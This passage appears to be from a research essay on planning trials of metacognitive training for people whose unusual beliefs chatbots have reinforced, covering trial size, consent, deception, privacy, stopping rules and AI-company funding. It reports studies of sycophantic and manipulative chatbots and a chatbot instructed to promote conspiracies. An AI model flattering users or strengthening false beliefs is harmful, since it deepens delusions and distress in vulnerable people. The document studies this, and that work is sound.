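Only about 70 of those 94,000 people would develop a delusion. Early trials therefore have to measure conviction and distress, which every participant can rate. Measuring new cases of illness would require much larger studies.

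The same rarity makes automatic detection unreliable. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of users with a delusion (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of the rest (its specificity). If 100 of 100,000 users have a delusion, the detector flags 90 of them, along with 4,995 users who don't have one. Only 1.8 per cent of its alarms are right. With a specificity of 99.9 per cent, nearly half would be right. In a clinic where one patient in ten had such a delusion, the original detector would be right two times in three, so it could help a clinician decide whom to ask. But a company that used it on all its users should respond to an alarm only in ways that are harmless to the 98 per cent of flagged users who have no delusion, such as giving a less flattering reply.

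### Trials already registered

Several registered trials are testing new forms of metacognitive training. The closest in delivery to a trial for chatbot users is a ten-week online group run by City, University of London, for patients from a psychosis service in Kent. Tundra Space lists it as *Effects of Online Metacognitive Training Group on Distressing Beliefs*. Patients need at least mild delusions on a standard interview scale to join, according to DecenTrialz's listing. According to Veeva's listing, the comparison group receives usual treatment, so the trial does not control for the attention patients get from the group sessions.

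Two other trials compare the standard programme with one that software personalises. The Polish Academy of Sciences leads the larger, a double-blind pilot described in DecenTrialz's *The Personalized Psychological Treatment for Psychosis*. Syfrah gives its target as 252 patients, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.35 between the versions. Tundra Space's *Personalized Metacognitive Training for Psychosis* lists the other, at a hospital in Strasbourg. Syfrah gives its target as 51, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8, which is larger than the likely effect of the whole programme. Veeva's *Metacognitive Training in Ultra High Risk* describes a trial closer to prevention, but it has only 30 participants, and both they and the researchers know who gets the training.

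The Australian and New Zealand registry ANZCTR lists a study of individual training (MCT+) in which an app records how often patients do their homework. Researchers could copy this feature, since people tend to overstate how much homework they do. A planned trial, also on Syfrah, involves generative AI and 204 people already in therapy, but it is not about psychosis.

### One trial in detail

The trial most worth running next would be a fourth-stage trial of heavy chatbot users who have a growing suspicion or grand idea but still have some doubt about it.

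| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | 424 adults who use chatbots at least seven hours a week, score high on a questionnaire of delusion-like ideas, and name a checkable belief they have discussed with a chatbot and hold with 30 to 90 per cent conviction |
| Not eligible | People with current psychosis, mania or suicidal intent, whom staff would help to find care |
| Course | Eight weekly one-hour video sessions with a trainer, based on individual metacognitive training and adapted to chatbots |
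| Comparison | Eight sessions of the same length, with equally trained staff, on everyday topics and digital skills such as editing photographs |
| Main outcomes | Conviction and distress about the named belief, each from 0 to 100, six months after the course |
| Other outcomes | Work or study, sleep, contact with other people, paranoia, self-esteem, and chatbot use from logs |
| Assessments | At the start, in week 4, at the end of the course, and 6 and 12 months later |

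The comparison group gets the same attention but no training in reasoning. Researchers have used similar comparison groups in shorter experiments. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), for example, some participants discussed their conspiracy belief with a chatbot for at least five rounds, while others had an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic.

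Interviewers who do not know which course a participant took would rate the main outcomes. Participants may accidentally reveal their course, so the interviewers would also record which one they think it was. If they guess right much more than half the time, the ratings are less trustworthy.

Having two main outcomes makes a false positive more likely, so each should meet a stricter threshold of 2.5 per cent. This raises the 15.7 in the formula to 19.0, so detecting an effect of 0.30 takes about 211 people per group. Adjusting for each person's starting score would cut that by a quarter if starting and final scores correlate at 0.5. Losing a quarter of the participants would cancel that reduction, so the target is 212 per group. With a standard deviation of 30 points, close to the spread at the end of the Feeling Safe trial, an effect of 0.30 is nine points of conviction. If the true effect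 were 0.20, the trial would need about 475 people per group, and a trial with 424 in total would often miss the effect.

A trial should not count weaker conviction in a false belief as success if distress rises. Participants would also rate their confidence in a well-founded belief of their own, such as that a particular friend is loyal. If that confidence also falls, the course is teaching general distrust. Short weekly ratings would show whether people become less certain in general before they become less convinced of the false belief, which trials of metacognitive training have not established.

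The trial would need chat logs as well as participants' own reports of how much they chat. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. It was his parents who reported his growing secrecy. Logs would show the hours of use, the share of use at night, the longest conversation and which model each participant was using. Companies will update their models during the trial, but because participants are assigned to courses at random, an update should affect both groups about equally.

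### Exposing people to a sycophantic chatbot

Researchers have already exposed thousands of people to chatbots that flatter or mislead. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts with fairly low stakes to limit distress. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) took a greater risk in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They analysed data from 3,996 Americans, about half of whom talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory. They enrolled only people who were unsure about the theory (between 25 and 75 on a 100-point belief scale), and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate.

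In the first of these experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points. A second chatbot then rebutted the false claims one by one, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant, who was initially unsure whether the government sprays chemicals to control behaviour, went from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. This experiment is the best evidence that researchers can undo such an effect. But the conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, participants gave their last rating straight after the correction, and the average could have fallen even if a few people stayed convinced.

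A researcher who instructs a chatbot to agree with delusion-prone people becomes responsible for what it then does, and nobody has shown that a correction works on this group. Some would argue that an experiment would add little risk because these people already use sycophantic chatbots at home, but it would be better to randomise the removal of sycophancy. Some participants would get a less agreeable chatbot, and the others would keep the one they already use. For healthy volunteers, a short exposure on a harmless subject seems acceptable if they can leave at any time and a correction follows.

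### Consent when insight is failing

Morrin and colleagues found a loss of insight in 40.5 per cent of the 185 reports they analysed. Some of these people may still have been able to consent to research. A man can be certain that a chatbot is conscious and still understand what a trial involves and that he is free to leave. Staff can check this by asking him to explain the trial in his own words.

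The Declaration of Helsinki sets stricter conditions for research on people who cannot consent. A legal representative must agree, the person must also agree if able to, and researchers should respect a refusal. The research must also be likely to benefit that person or carry only minimal risk and burden. Under the declaration, researchers should also weigh the harm of exclusion. If a cautious committee excluded everyone who cannot consent, doctors of the most severely ill patients would have no evidence to guide their treatment.

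The trial above can avoid most of this problem by enrolling people while they still have doubts, then checking their understanding again at each assessment. At the start, participants could also write a statement of what should happen if they become ill, including whom staff may call and whether researchers may keep collecting data. This would adapt the digital safety plan that Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes for patients to research. If someone later refuses to continue, the refusal should override the statement, although staff may still need to get urgent help.

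Recruitment should not require participants to accept that their belief is false. An advertisement could truthfully invite people who have long conversations with chatbots about an idea that matters to them.

### Deception and debriefing

Researchers who study sycophancy often have to hide it from participants, because telling them about it is one of the treatments being tested. Ibrahim and colleagues told participants afterwards that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's agreeable stance and that it was not a real judgement of anyone's behaviour. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants sought practical advice from a chatbot that could have a hidden incentive to manipulate them, and learned about the incentives in a full debriefing.

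The objection is that people cannot give informed consent to something they don't know about, and the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to explain a study's aims and methods. Researchers can partly address this by telling volunteers beforehand that some details will be withheld until the end, and letting them decide whether to accept that. They should also measure whether the debriefing worked, because participants may not read a page of text at the end of a survey. Costello and colleagues did this by asking participants to rate their belief a third time.

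Researchers should never deceive delusion-prone people or patients. In a deceptive study, a participant who suspects that hidden people are controlling what he reads would learn at the debriefing that the researchers had been doing so. The trial above needs no deception, because staff can describe both courses and honestly say that nobody knows whether either helps.

### What the comparison group must still get

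The Declaration of Helsinki normally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one, but allows a placebo or no treatment where none is proven. Nobody has proven a treatment for beliefs that a chatbot has reinforced, so researchers may withhold the course from one group. But both groups should still get ordinary protection: crisis numbers, advice on sleep, a named staff member to call, and whatever safeguards their chatbot already has.

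This will make the difference between the groups smaller, and some researchers may prefer a comparison with no help at all because it needs fewer participants. But that comparison would be less useful, since it wouldn't show what a course adds to these cheap measures. If the course works, the comparison group should be able to take it after the last assessment. The declaration requires researchers to arrange this kind of access before a trial starts.

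### Experiments by companies

Only a company with many millions of users could easily run a trial with 47,000 people per group. Companies routinely compare versions of their products without asking each user. Facebook did so in 2012, when it changed the number of emotional posts shown to nearly 690,000 people, and it drew heavy criticism after the results came out two years later.

Defenders of such experiments point out that a company may release the same change to everyone without studying it, which is no safer. Users had not agreed to OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, and a randomised comparison on a small share of them could have revealed the harm earlier. Critics reply that accepting a product's terms is not consent to psychological research, and that the users most at risk are the least likely to notice a change.

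The strength of both arguments depends on what the company changes. If it gives users a new safeguard in random order and everyone has it within a few weeks, nobody is worse off. An independent committee could reasonably approve that with a public notice and a way to opt out. But making a chatbot more flattering for some users as an experiment should require each person's consent. The World Medical Association holds that all organisations involved in medical research should follow its principles, but a company can avoid this by calling the same comparison product testing. Regulators could close this gap by requiring companies to register any experiment that measures users' mental health and to publish the result.

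Hudon and Stip propose a framework, modelled on drug safety monitoring, for tracking psychiatric harms linked to AI. Reports collected this way would have no comparison group, but they could reveal harms too rare for a trial of 424 people to detect.

### Access to private chats

Researchers cannot learn much about spirals without reading some conversations. López González reports a suggestion that people with AI-associated psychosis might have become ill anyway, but later or less severely. Dated messages would help test this because they show what a person believed before the chatbot agreed. But the messages may also describe a marriage, a diagnosis or a crime, and they contain details about relatives and colleagues who never consented to take part.

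Existing studies show how much work it takes to protect privacy. For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues ran software that replaced identifying details, and then eight researchers read the candidate excerpts to catch what it had missed. Morrin and colleagues received their 185 reports only after the support group had removed names and contact details. They are allowed to use the data only for a non-commercial academic study, and they do not publish the free text.

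A trial can collect less data by using software on the participant's own computer that counts messages, records their times, and sends only those figures to the researchers. Participants could separately choose whether to share excerpts about the named belief. This sample would be biased, since people may leave out whatever embarrasses them, but the main outcomes do not depend on the excerpts.

Reading the chats also creates a duty to act. One of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues collected died by suicide. Staff who read messages as they arrive have to be ready to respond to a threat at any hour, while staff who read them months later may find a threat that nobody answered. Researchers should tell participants when their messages will be read, so that nobody wrongly assumes someone is watching over them. Live monitoring could also harm people who fear surveillance, which is another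 reason to collect only counts and times by default.

### When to stop

The trial needs a stopping rule for each participant and one for the study as a whole. A clinician should call the same day if a participant reports suicidal thoughts, several nights with almost no sleep, or a plan to act on the belief. If a participant's conviction rises by 20 points between assessments, a clinician should call within a few days. Participants who stop the course should stay in the follow-up if they are willing, so that dropouts do not bias the result.

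For the trial as a whole, a committee independent of the researchers should compare serious adverse events in the two groups. If 12 events had occurred and at least 10 were in the course group, the committee would have a good reason to pause recruitment and examine each case, because a split like that would happen by chance alone only about one time in 50. The committee does not have to wait for statistical significance if an exercise clearly caused even one event.

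Stopping early because the course seems to work is harder to justify. Early results are unstable, and trials stopped because those results look good tend to exaggerate the benefit. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should reconsider a trial when they have conclusive proof, which 100 people's ratings at the end of a course would not provide. The six-month follow-up matters more because a chatbot will have had time to rebuild the belief by then.

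### Money from AI companies

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for outside research in December 2025 and later drew more than 1,000 applications. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) argue that such programmes earn companies goodwill for little money. The grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median research project grant from the main American funder of mental health research was $642,918 in 2024. Small studies tend to be inconclusive, which can benefit a company facing lawsuits. Matias and Epps also object that OpenAI withheld its records of how people use ChatGPT, the data researchers need most.

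The trial above illustrates their point about size. It involves nearly 3,400 hours of sessions. At an illustrative rate of $60 an hour, the sessions alone would cost about twice OpenAI's largest grant.

Company-funded research can produce unflattering results. OpenAI and Google both supported DelusionEval, and Moore and colleagues reported substantial rates of delusional behaviour in models from both. But funding can affect who takes part in a study. Matias and Epps have found that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. A trial that recruited through a support group could lose participants for the same reason.

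Charities are an alternative source of funding, though the projects they fund can still involve companies. King's College London's *Nearly 5m Wellcome funding to support young people with psychosis and depression* describes a chatbot project that has both funding from a medical charity and a commercial partner. Matias and Epps suggest that AI companies commit 3 to 5 per cent of their research budgets to independent safety science. If an independent body distributed that money, researchers could accept it along with access to models and data. The company should have no say over the trial's design, analysis or publication, and the researchers should register the trial before enrolling anyone.

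### Unusual and religious beliefs

A trial that recruits people with unusual beliefs could treat religion as a symptom. Among the 102 reports in which raters found delusions, 18 had religious themes and 17 had mystical or "technospiritual" ones. A psychiatrist might object that religious delusions are real and sometimes dangerous, so ignoring everything religious would leave out people who need help. Believers could fairly answer that outsiders are poor judges of which beliefs are normal in a community they do not know.

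Researchers can reduce the problem by selecting people based on how a belief affects them. The trial could admit only people who have had distress, lost sleep, or trouble at work or at home since the conversations began, whatever the belief is about. Each participant would choose a belief to work on that evidence could settle. For example, a woman who prays and also thinks a chatbot has given her the date of a disaster could work on the date. The course would not address her faith, and researchers would not count weaker faith as a benefit.

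Some cases will remain difficult. No agreed test could settle whether a chatbot is conscious, for example, so the trainer could leave that question open and work on a claim that follows from the belief, such as that the chatbot remembers the user when its memory is off. With the participant's permission, the team could also consult someone from the participant's community before deciding that a borderline belief is a delusion.
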